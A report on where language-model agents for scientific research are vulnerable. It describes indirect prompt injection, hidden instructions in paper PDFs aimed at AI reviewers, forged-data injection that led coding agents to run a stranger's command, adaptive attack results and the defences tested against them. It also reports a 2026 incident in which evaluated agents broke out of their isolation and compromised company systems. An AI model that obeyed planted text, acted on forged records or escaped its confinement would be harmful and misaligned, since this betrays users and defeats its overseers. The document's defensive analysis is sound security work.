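# Sources of vulnerability in language-model agents for scientific research

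## What a scientific agent is and what it adds to a language model

A scientific agent is software that uses a language model to do research work, such as searching the literature, analysing data, writing and running code, and in some laboratories operating instruments. Many researchers call such a system an AI scientist. Chemists built two of the best-known early examples in 2023 using GPT-4, and the systems have grown a good deal since. One called Kosmos works for hours on a single task, reading thousands of papers and running tens of thousands of lines of analysis code, according to *Speak to a Protein*, a paper about an assistant for protein analysis. Kosmos is not typical, however. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* notes that in catalysis, most work with language models is still proof of concept, with hand-picked tools and a lot of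 human oversight.

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, so a wrong or dangerous reply has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent acts on its own replies, and much of what it reads comes from people its user has never met. Most of the agent's added vulnerability stems from these two facts.

### The loop

Call a language model with no tools, retrieval or stored memory a *bare model*. It is a map from text to text:

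$$y = M(x)$$

The user writes $x$ and reads $y$. (Strictly, $M$ gives a probability for each possible reply and the software draws one, so the same $x$ can produce different replies. Nothing below depends on that.)

An agent calls the same model again and again. Yao and colleagues gave the loop its now standard form in *ReAct* (2022), a name that joins "reason" and "act". Write $c_t$ for the *context* at step $t$, meaning all the text the model receives before its next output, whoever wrote it. Then:

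$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The model, now written $\pi$, chooses an action $a_t$ based on the context. Usually the action is a *tool call*, a structured request that outside software carries out. The environment $E$ is everything that responds to the model's actions, such as a search engine, a Python interpreter, or a robot. Its response $o_t$ is called *environmental feedback*. The software appends the action and the response to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer.

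ReAct expanded the set of choices available to the agent. If $A$ is the set of actions on the outside world, the agent chooses from $A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. An item from $\mathcal{L}$ is a "thought", text the model writes for its own later use. A thought changes nothing outside and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, so the agent's plans and the tools' output are in the same running text.

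The starting context has parts too:

$$c_0 = (s, d, m, u)$$

Here $s$ is the developer's standing instructions, $d$ the descriptions of the available tools, $m$ any notes from earlier sessions, and $u$ the user's request.

Now draw a *trust boundary*, the line between what the user controls and what others can alter. For the bare model it is easy to draw, because $x$ lies on the user's side. (Users do paste strangers' text into chat windows, so the line leaks a little. But then the user picked the text, and the worst result is a bad reply.) In the agent, outside material can cross the line at five points:

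- $o_t$, in every round: web pages, files, program output, instrument readings.
- $d$, whenever someone else wrote the tool and its description.
- $m$, because the agent wrote its notes after reading earlier observations.
- $E$ itself, since a tool may run other people's code. What enters here is behaviour, not text.
- $\pi$, through the model's training data.

Only the last of these also applies to the bare model.

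*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper about agents that run computer infrastructure, identifies three properties of the loop that matter for security. Tool results re-enter the context and can influence later tool choices. The agent decides at run time which tool to use and with what inputs, so nobody can list its actions beforehand. And memory can carry a single bad input into later sessions. Because of the first property, a run of six actions contains fifteen pairs in which an earlier result could influence a later action, if the software keeps the whole context.

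### A made-up example: the dye

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to find better conditions for making a dye. The agent takes six steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Who or what can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Looks for papers on the dye | Abstracts, passages, web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page |
| 2. Data | Downloads a dataset of past reactions | A file of conditions and yields | Whoever compiled it, hosts it or uploaded a copy |
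| 3. Code | Runs an analysis script from another group | Results, files, error messages | The script's authors, and the authors of every package it loads |
| 4. Command | Sends a temperature, a time and a solvent to a synthesis robot | A confirmation or an error | The maker of the robot's software, and anyone with access to it |
| 5. Measurement | Reads the yield | A number | The state of the instrument, and anyone who can reach its files |
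| 6. Notes | Saves what it learned | Nothing yet; the notes return as $m$ next time | Everyone in the rows above, at one remove |

After step 5, the agent can return to step 4 with new conditions. A laboratory that runs this cycle on automated equipment is a self-driving laboratory.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says science has an advantage over business, politics or war because "nature is honest". An experiment may be noisy or hard to interpret, but the physical world is not trying to fool anyone. This is true of the flask in step 5, but less true of the number the agent receives, which comes through an instrument and its software. It does not apply to steps 1 to 3, where everything the agent receives is other people's work.

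King's own history shows what the language model changed. His robot Adam, which studied yeast genes in the 2000s, held its background knowledge and its competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart, ran them on laboratory robots and revised the probabilities. So machines were choosing and running experiments well before language models. But nothing in the design as King describes it gave a sentence in somebody's paper a route into the choice of the next experiment. Steps 1 to 3 of the dye run are such a route. (King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that form and revise hypotheses as Adam did. Most writers use it more loosely.)

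### Coscientist and ChemCrow

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an agent built around a copy of GPT-4 called the Planner. The Planner had four commands. GOOGLE passed a question to a second language model, which searched the web, read pages and returned an answer. PYTHON ran calculations in an isolated container, to protect the user's machine from unexpected actions. DOCUMENTATION searched instrument manuals. EXPERIMENT ran code on laboratory hardware or produced a procedure for a person to follow.

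The software gave the Planner both the chemist's request, $u$, and the output of every command, $o_t$, as *user messages*. An answer built from a web page therefore had the same standing as the chemist's own words, and the format didn't mark the trust boundary between them. Roughly half of what the web module retrieved was Wikipedia pages, which anyone can edit.

In the main demonstration, Coscientist had to carry out two well-known coupling reactions on a liquid-handling robot. It looked up the chemistry, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program used the wrong command name for the heater–shaker, a module released after GPT-4's training data was collected. Coscientist then consulted the manual and corrected the program, which ran, and chemical analysis found the target product of each reaction. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. The loop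 worked as its designers hope, using outside information to fill a gap in the model's knowledge.

In another test, similar to the dye example, Boiko and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which it picked reaction conditions, learned the yield and picked again, for at most 20 rounds. Its choices improved as the results came in. The game looked up each yield in published datasets in which chemists had already measured every combination of conditions. No instrument could drift or clog during play, so the test does not show how GPT-4 would cope with a false reading.

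Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, gave GPT-4 eighteen tools and called the result ChemCrow. To use a tool, the model writes a thought, then the tool's name and an input. Text generation pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and pastes the result into the context after the word "Observation", and the model continues from there. ChemCrow made an insect repellent and three catalysts on an IBM robotic platform. When the platform rejected a procedure, for example because it specified too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the procedure until the platform accepted it. The software asked the user for permission before starting a synthesis.

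In another trial, a user had ChemCrow clean a dataset, train a small predictive model on it and propose a new light-absorbing molecule, much as in steps 2 and 3 of the dye run. The target was an absorption peak at 369 nanometres. The molecule's measured peak was at 336, which Bran and colleagues call approximately the desired property. The agent's conclusion was limited by the quality of the data and the fitted model behind it.

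### What the bare model already gets wrong

An agent inherits the faults of the model inside it, and these are not new with agents.

Language models can make false statements. Boiko and colleagues asked several models without web access for procedures to make seven common compounds, and every model gave an incorrect procedure for ibuprofen.

*Outdated knowledge.* A model knows nothing of what appeared after its training data ended, the heater–shaker module being a small example.

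Language models can be weak at reasoning. Bran and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could not reliably multiply two five-digit numbers or turn a systematic chemical name into the right structure.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get help that the model's developers trained it to refuse. Scientific language can disguise such attempts, and *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that safety-trained models can still suggest dangerous chemical combinations when the request is framed as scientific.

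The first three examples come from 2023 models, so they are not a reliable measure of current ones, though the categories are less dated.

Tools help with some of this, which is why people build agents in the first place. With web search, Coscientist's GPT-4 module reached an acceptable answer on ibuprofen and full marks in every trial on four other compounds. When four expert chemists compared ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 across fourteen tasks, they strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder ones, though they rated the quality of reasoning about equal. That makes sense, since the same model did the reasoning in both. (A language model that Bran and colleagues set to grade the same answers preferred plain GPT-4, whose replies were more fluent and less accurate.)

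But Bran and colleagues acknowledge that wrong tool outputs can lead the agent to wrong conclusions. The search that makes up for old training data is also step 1 of the dye run, where text written by strangers first reaches the agent. A developer cannot block all such text from the search without losing the newer information it provides.

### Three causes of harm

A *vulnerability* is a property of a system that lets an attacker, or an ordinary fault, cause an outcome the user did not want. The *attack surface* is the set of points where an outsider can put something into the system or get something out. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey about robots, defines the attack surface more narrowly, as the earliest boundary at which an adversary can act directly, and distinguishes entry, propagation and consequence. This distinction is also useful for the dye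 run, where a false number can enter at step 2, pass through the script at step 3 and cause harm at step 4, when the robot heats the flask. Inspecting only step 4 would not reveal the error, because the robot did exactly what the agent told it to do.

Suppose the flask does overheat. There are three quite different stories that could lie behind it.

- *A malicious user.* The chemist wanted a dangerous result and disguised the request.
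- *A malicious third party.* Someone altered the temperatures in the dataset, or planted instructions in a paper for the agent to read and follow (indirect prompt injection). The chemist is the victim.
- *An honest fault.* The person who compiled the dataset mixed Fahrenheit with Celsius, or a sensor drifted, or the model misread a table.

The robot's log might look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is aimed at the malicious user and does little when the request is innocent but the data has been poisoned. Repeating a measurement catches many accidental faults but may not catch any attacks.

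*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, describes the third-party case. The adversary controls or influences web pages, documents, code repositories or tool outputs that the agent encounters, and needs no access to the model's internals and no earlier break-in. The paper also treats the model itself as untrusted, like the web pages, and recommends that outside software check each action against a security policy. It argues that an agent's policy has to suit the particular task and change as the work goes on, and that writing such policies reliably is still an open problem. On this view, the cause of a bad action matters much less. A hard limit on the robot's temperature stops the overheating in all three stories, but only if somebody thought to set it, and it would not catch a falsified yield.

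One kind of event fits poorly under the three causes. The same paper cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the paper, the agents exploited the systems meant to confine them without direction from an outside attacker. This report groups the incident with honest faults because no person intended it, although "honest" does not describe the agents' behavior well.

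### Tang and colleagues' five modules

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of where scientific agents are weak. The preprint, later revised for *Nature Communications* as *Risks of AI scientists* (2025), divides the agent into five modules and assigns weaknesses to each. The middle column of the table shows how the modules relate to the loop.

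| Module | Place in the loop | Weaknesses that Tang and colleagues assign to it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | $\pi$ | Factual errors; jailbreaks; poor reasoning; outdated knowledge |
| Planning | Thoughts, in $\mathcal{L}$ | Little awareness of long-term risk; wasted effort and endless loops; trouble with several goals or tools at once |
| Action | The choice of $a_t$ | Too little supervision of tool use; missing rules for how people and agents interact |
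| External tools | $E$ | Wrong commands to equipment, such as a robotic arm that handles chemicals |
| Memory and knowledge | $m$, and the stored part of $o_t$ | Gaps in specialist safety knowledge; poor human feedback; missing or misread environmental feedback; unreliable sources |

The table is a good checklist of places to look for weaknesses, but it is not evidence that any of them is common or severe. The article is a perspective piece with no experiments, and Tang and colleagues write that they "neither developed nor tested specific exploits". They mention initial validation tests on chemical synthesis agents but give no data from them. They also doubt that their analysis applies to well-designed systems with comprehensive safety measures, so it is unclear which real systems it does apply to.

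Of the thirteen weaknesses that the journal version lists under their own headings, twelve are failures of competence or supervision: the agent does not know enough, does not plan well, or has nobody watching it. Only jailbreaks require an adversary, and that adversary is the user. Tang and colleagues sort risks by the user's intent, into malicious requests and unintended consequences. They mention third parties only in passing, for instance when they cite work on fake medical papers that corrupt databases. This limited attention to third parties is clearest in their treatment of tools. In the preprint, they say that tools bring vulnerabilities but name none. In the journal version, they add the robotic arm and attribute the difficulty to the agent's ability to use its tools, not to the tools themselves.

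Security researchers come at it from the opposite side. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents in general and catalogued 284 distinct attacks. They left out ordinary model errors and hallucinations on purpose. The largest group in their catalogue consists of attacks on tools, on the actions agents take through them, and on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. So the module with the thinnest entry in Tang and colleagues' account is the one where this review found the most to count. (The number of published attacks reflects what researchers chose to study as well as what is weak, so the count is no measure of risk.)

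Other schemes include parts of an agent that have no module of their own among Tang and colleagues' five. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers, including coordination between agents and the wider ecosystem around them. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scientific Intelligence*, include a verifier, which checks intermediate results for accuracy and plausibility before they enter memory. In the dye run, it would sit between steps 5 and 6.

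Both accidents and attacks matter, although a laboratory will probably meet far more unit errors than saboteurs. If an agent accidentally mishandles one file in a thousand, the chemist can expect about one bad run in a thousand, but an attacker who finds out which file it mishandles can supply that file every time. The usual scientific protections, such as repeats, controls and independent sources, rely on errors being unrelated to one another. Comparing three datasets in step 2 will often expose one that was carelessly compiled, but it doesn't help if the same person uploaded all three.

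## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

When the agent in the dye example searches the literature for reaction conditions, it may open a page that also contains an instruction meant for the agent, such as to recommend a certain supplier or send a file to some address. The chemist did not write this instruction and will probably never see it. In the basic loop, whether the agent follows it depends on the language model alone.

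### One sequence of tokens

The formula for the loop, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t)$, has commas in it, which suggests that the parts of the context stay apart. In the software they don't. A language model reads tokens, which are short pieces of text turned into numbers, and before each call the software joins everything into one row of them:

$$(s, d, m, u, a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots) \;\longrightarrow\; w_1 w_2 w_3 \dots w_n$$

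Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, explain how a model distinguishes instructions from other text. A template puts a marker before each part of the input to show its role: system instructions, user message or tool output. Only these markers distinguish the parts, and the same attention mechanism (which relates tokens to one another) processes every token, whoever wrote it. The model has learned from many training examples that text after a user marker is usually a request and text after a tool marker is usually material to work on, but no part of the system enforces this.

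Models also follow role markers, the tags that show whether text comes from a user, a tool or another source, fairly loosely. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in five role markers and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the roles apart. Because the passages were identical, the probe could only pick up the model's internal sense of who was speaking. When a text's style conflicted with its marker, the style influenced that sense more than the marker did. A tool's output that reads like a user's request can therefore register as one inside the model.

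Databases have a similar vulnerability. If a web form asks for a surname and the program pastes the answer into a database query, a visitor who types the right punctuation followed by a command can end the surname early and have the database run the command. A reliable fix is for the program to send the query first, with an empty slot for the surname, so that the database parses the query before any surname arrives. The database then treats whatever the visitor types only as a surname.

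A research agent has no obvious equivalent of that slot, because documents legitimately contain instructions. Coscientist repaired its heater–shaker program by reading a manual, and the chemist wanted it to do what the manual said. A rule against following any instruction found in a document would have blocked the repair. The agent has to work out whether the user would want each instruction followed, which a parser cannot decide.

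### Who writes the text and who is harmed

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but the attacks involve different people.

| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user, to get help the model's developers trained it to refuse | The people against whom the user turns that help |
| Direct prompt injection | The user, to override the system instructions | The company that runs the product |
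| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, in material the agent will read | Usually the user |

Refusal training gives limited protection against indirect injection because the hidden instruction can ask for something ordinary. For example, an instruction to send a chemist's file might be harmful only because the file contains unpublished results and the chemist didn't ask to send it.

Greshake and colleagues described the indirect attack in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research delegated to agents, reports that they demonstrated the attack on working products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat, and described uses such as data theft and self-spreading worms. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) recounts how the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed in March 2023 that hidden text on a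 personal web page could make Bing's model give false information.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* argues that research agents are in a different position from consumer chatbots because "the corpus is the input". A literature agent reads little besides documents written by strangers, while a person can use a chatbot for months without showing it any.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

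Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a job, after a user had made an innocent request and the agent had called some tools. The attacker could fill in one stretch of text in the last thing the agent read, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. The attacker had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, give a final answer that hid it. In one scenario the user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

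Attackers could see the whole conversation up to that point and which tools the agent had used, though not the full definitions of those tools. They knew the exact action they needed to cause, saw the agent's reply to each attempt, and could try again.

| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (shopping, health care, finance and similar) | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use (screenshots, mouse and keyboard) | 8 | 3.13% |
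| Coding (reading and changing software repositories) | 15 | 2.51% |

(The percentages leave out four scenarios from an opening round.)

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. General ability, as measured by a test of difficult science questions, correlated only weakly with the attack success rate across all the models, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on that test.

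Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because real attackers seldom know so much about the conversation. But the rates also seem to understate the risk in one respect, because they average over all attempts, including clumsy first tries, and a real attacker needs only one text that works. Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

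Successful attacks also carried over between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of them, and the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones withstand the same attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That figure doesn't cover new attacks, which the paper's own experiment tests (below).

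### Hidden text in scientific papers

Most of the evidence on hidden instructions in scientific papers comes from peer review. A person reading a PDF sees the drawn page, while a program extracts characters from the file, so an author can put text where only the program will find it. *IntraGuard* (2026) mentions text beyond the visible edge of the page and text in the file's metadata. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes altered fonts, which make the letters on the page differ from the characters a program extracts.

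Hidden text in a document matters only if it survives extraction. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested common extraction tools and found that hidden text can reach the model as ordinary text.

Some authors have hidden requests for a favourable review in their manuscripts, hoping reviewers would give the PDF to a chatbot. *Publish to Perish* (2025) first tested this on GPT-4o with two papers that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rejected. The full study covered 26 rejected papers and four commercial models. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on machine-written reviews, summarizes the study as finding that carefully written hidden prompts could reliably change the tone of a review or stop the model from producing one. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* cites a rise in review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

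*IntraGuard* reports that the organisers of the 2026 ICML conference also used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke its policies, and that they rejected the submissions of 398 of these reviewers without review.

All these cases targeted reviewing tools, which read one paper and write one judgement, and none tested a research agent. Hidden text would probably reach a research agent by the same route, since it uses similar software to read PDFs, but the harm could be smaller or greater. It could be smaller because the agent reads many papers, so a planted claim is only one of many. It could be greater because the agent has tools, so a planted order can lead to an action.

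The nearest test is by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*. Their agent did three rounds of searching and wrote a report with a ranking, but it read web pages about invented consumer products, not papers. The attacker added three pages promoting one product, each ending with a sentence that asked AI assistants to rank it first. The product came first in 5% of runs when there were plenty of honest pages and in 1% when there were few. Neither figure differed significantly from the result with no attack, which was zero. The sentence was fixed, however, and the attacker never revised it, so this was a crude attack. (In the same experiment, pages with false information and no instructions did much better. They belong with falsified data, which a later section covers.)

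### From one document to a thousand

A low success rate per document can still add up over a long search. Suppose that 1% of the documents an agent reads are hostile and that 5% of hostile documents succeed. Both numbers are made up. Each document then hijacks the agent with probability $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$, and over 1,000 documents

$$P(\text{at least one hijack}) = 1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{1000} = 1 - 0.9995^{1000} \approx 0.39.$$

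Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers in an average run, according to its developers, so 1,000 is a reasonable number. If only 0.5% of hostile documents succeed, the lowest rate in the competition, the estimate falls to about 5%.

The formula assumes that each document hijacks the model independently of the others, which may not hold when hostile documents contain copied text. About ten of the thousand documents are hostile, and if all ten contain the same text, the model may follow all of them or none. In that extreme case the chance of a hijack is 5%, not 39%. The average number of hijacks per run is still one half, because the 5% of runs that are hijacked are each hijacked ten times.

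Hostile documents may also cluster by topic. Suppose attackers target one topic in ten and write 10% of the documents on it. The overall share is still 1%, but an agent working on that topic faces a risk of more than 99%, and an agent working on any other topic faces none. The 39% estimate would be far too low for the first agent and far too high for the second.

Attackers can also choose where to put their text. Luo and colleagues describe an attack called WARP that rewrites about 13 words on one popular, user-editable page. Agents then retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of research runs. An attacker who can do this doesn't need to plant text in 1% of the literature. The 5% figure will also change if the attacker can watch failures and revise the text.

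### Forged facts instead of orders

The attacks described so far all depend on a sentence that gives the agent an order. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agent data injection, in which the attacker instead forges information that the agent mistakes for trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author or the record of an earlier tool call.

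Write $I$ for the instructions, $T$ for data that the tool itself generates (who sent an email, for example) and $U$ for content that anyone can write (the body of the email). The attacker can only add text $A$ to $U$. An injected order works if the model behaves as though $A$ were part of the instructions:

$$M(I,\, T,\, U \Vert A) \approx M(I \Vert A,\, T,\, U)$$

Data injection works if the model behaves as though $A$ were part of the trusted data:

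$$M(I,\, T,\, U \Vert A) \approx M(I,\, T \Vert A,\, U)$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means that the attacker's text is embedded in what stands before it.

To get from $U$ to $T$, the attacker imitates the punctuation that separates one field or record from the next. The model then reads the body of one email as two emails, the second apparently from a colleague. An attack on a database needs the exact characters that the parser recognises, and programmers can neutralise those. A language model reads structure approximately, and Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often accepted imitations with the wrong punctuation, which a parser would reject. On JSON, a common format for structured data, such imitations worked about as well as closer ones, in roughly 36% to 43% of tests. On web-page data, the wrong punctuation worked in 20% to 53% of tests, compared with 100% for the right punctuation.

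They tried the attack on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one case, a user asked the agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer. A stranger's comment contained a forged second comment under a maintainer's name, and the agent ran the stranger's command. In another, the description of a proposed code change contained a forged record showing that the agent had already inspected some harmless code. The agent then accepted the real code, which was malicious, without inspecting it. The agents asked the user for approval, but their explanations repeated the forged facts. In the dye run, a stranger could use the same trick to forge a comment about the analysis script from the script's authors.

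Across six models with no special defence, the standard forgery succeeded in 31% to 43% of tests on JSON and in 33% to 100% of tests on web-page data. Choi and colleagues then ran a GPT-5.2 agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks such as email and banking. Injected orders succeeded 0.2% of the time and forged data 49.1% of the time. Defences made less difference than one might hope:

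| Defence | What it does | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | | 49.1% |
| Input detector | Looks for smuggled orders in incoming text | 50.0% |
| Output checker | A second model compares each action with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes the list of steps before reading anything | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds unpredictable characters to genuine field names | 28.7% |
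| Separate reader | A model without tools reads the untrusted text | 25.0% |
| Action rules | Blocks tool calls that break a written policy | 22.2% |
| Strict data-flow tracking | Follows untrusted data through every step and restricts its use | 0% |

The input detector flagged 326 of 935 injected instructions but none of the 108 forgeries, which contain false information and no instructions. The forgeries also left little for the output checker to detect, because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, using the false information.

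These results come from tests of a single model in simulated offices, and the attacker knew the format of the data. Real attackers could often learn the format too, because the code for many agents and tools is public.

### Can training remove the flaw?

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that no defense can perfectly prevent a model from following hidden instructions if it represents instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation. The paper compares such models with ordinary computers, which store programs and data in the same memory. No single fix made those computers secure, so engineers had to combine several.

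*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers, meaning functions $D$ that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Suppose that $D$ leaves every safe prompt unchanged and that $D$ is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose also that the space of prompts is connected. Then there is a prompt $b$ exactly on the edge of the safe region, with safe prompts $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that come ever closer to it, and

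$$D(b) = \lim_{n\to\infty} D(x_n) = \lim_{n\to\infty} x_n = b.$$

So the wrapper lets $b$ through unchanged, although $b$ is not safe. The result is limited because $b$ is only borderline, real text is not continuous, and the theorem does not cover a system that can refuse a prompt.

Neither argument shows how often the flaw would occur. Training might make it too rare to matter even if nobody can remove it entirely, so how much training helps is an empirical question.

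Developers train models to give system instructions priority over user requests, and user requests priority over text from tools. This works well against fixed attacks, as the 0.2% attack success rate for GPT-5.2 suggests, but attackers who adapt their injections succeed more often. Hofer and colleagues used a search in which one model writes an injection, sees the result and revises it. About 5% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5, and the search succeeded at least once in 30% of cases when given four independent tries. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 45% of attempts succeeded. Injections developed on small open models did not work against GPT-5, so an attacker probably needs access to the target model or one like it.

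Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a stronger attacker from sixteen agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker tried to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's task. Because the call was harmless, the model could refuse the injected request only for coming from the wrong source, not for being dangerous. The results below are for attacking agents run with Gemini 4 Argon.

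| Model under attack | Scenarios in which it held for 150 attempts | Scenarios in which it held to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much more robust than the models before it, but attackers improve too. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Argon resisted it in every scenario for 150 attempts. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, so these rates don't apply to the finished products. A stranger would also rarely get to observe 320 attempts against a chemist's own agent, although anyone can practise on the same commercial model.

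More training on attacks does not always help, either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH trained one copy of a small model on the output of each of two attack tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. At worst, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger set in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other model in 11. The researchers say this happened because the attack tools kept rewording a few tricks.

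The content of the training seems to matter more. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, trained small models on explanations of their own failures. An adaptive attacker then succeeded less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 60% against Meta SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains models to ignore orders in outside text. With no attack under way, the training raised one model's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks from 28% to 37% but lowered another's from 61% to 52%.

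So training cuts the success rate a great deal, and no model in these experiments has got it to zero against a persistent attacker.

### Filters, and keeping untrusted text from the planner

Simpler defences leave the model unchanged. Some work through the prompt, for example by marking off sections of text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested one defence of each of these two kinds. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

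*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though by a smaller margin. It compared the most successful attack of each type against each of several defences on a small model. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked each reply before the user received it. This filter probably worked because the developer knew the secret and could search for it. A chemist who wants to filter out bad solvent recommendations has no list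 of them to search for.

The more ambitious approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. In a dual-model design, a planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and fills in values for the planner to use. An order hidden in a document never reaches the planner, but a forged fact can still cause the second model to pass on a wrong value, which is why Choi and colleagues measured a 25% attack success rate for this design. The rate fell to zero only with the strict version of CaMeL, a system that also labels each value with its origin and restricts what the agent may do with it. That version reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 86.5% to 36.5%. The milder defences reduced it much less, to 83.3% with random tags and 81.4% with action rules.

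Those were office tasks, where the user's request often determines the plan. In research, as Luo and colleagues point out, what an agent reads determines what it searches for next. In the dye run, a planner that never sees the papers could still decide to search, download a dataset and run a script, but it could not notice that a paper mentions a promising solvent nobody had asked about. The chemist could let the reader pass on only the names of solvents, or a temperature within set limits. This would block hidden instructions, but not a false temperature within those limits.

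## Tools that act with the researcher's authority

The model will follow some hidden instructions, and the harm they do depends on the agent's tools. A model without tools can only suggest deleting a folder of old results, but an agent with a command line can delete it. The operating system checks whether the account that sent the command has permission to delete things there, but not where the instruction came from.

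An agent usually acts through the researcher's account. In step 3 of the dye run, the agent runs an analysis script from another group. If it does this under the chemist's login, the script can read everything the chemist can, which may include unpublished yields, a shared drive, and the credentials (passwords and access keys) for the group's cloud storage and computing cluster. The script could also spend the group's computing budget or send email from the chemist's account. It has the same access whether it is malicious or just contains an ordinary bug.

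### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that one party tricks into using authority that another party gave it. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Around 1977, Tymshare's customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company's engineers had given the compiler permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

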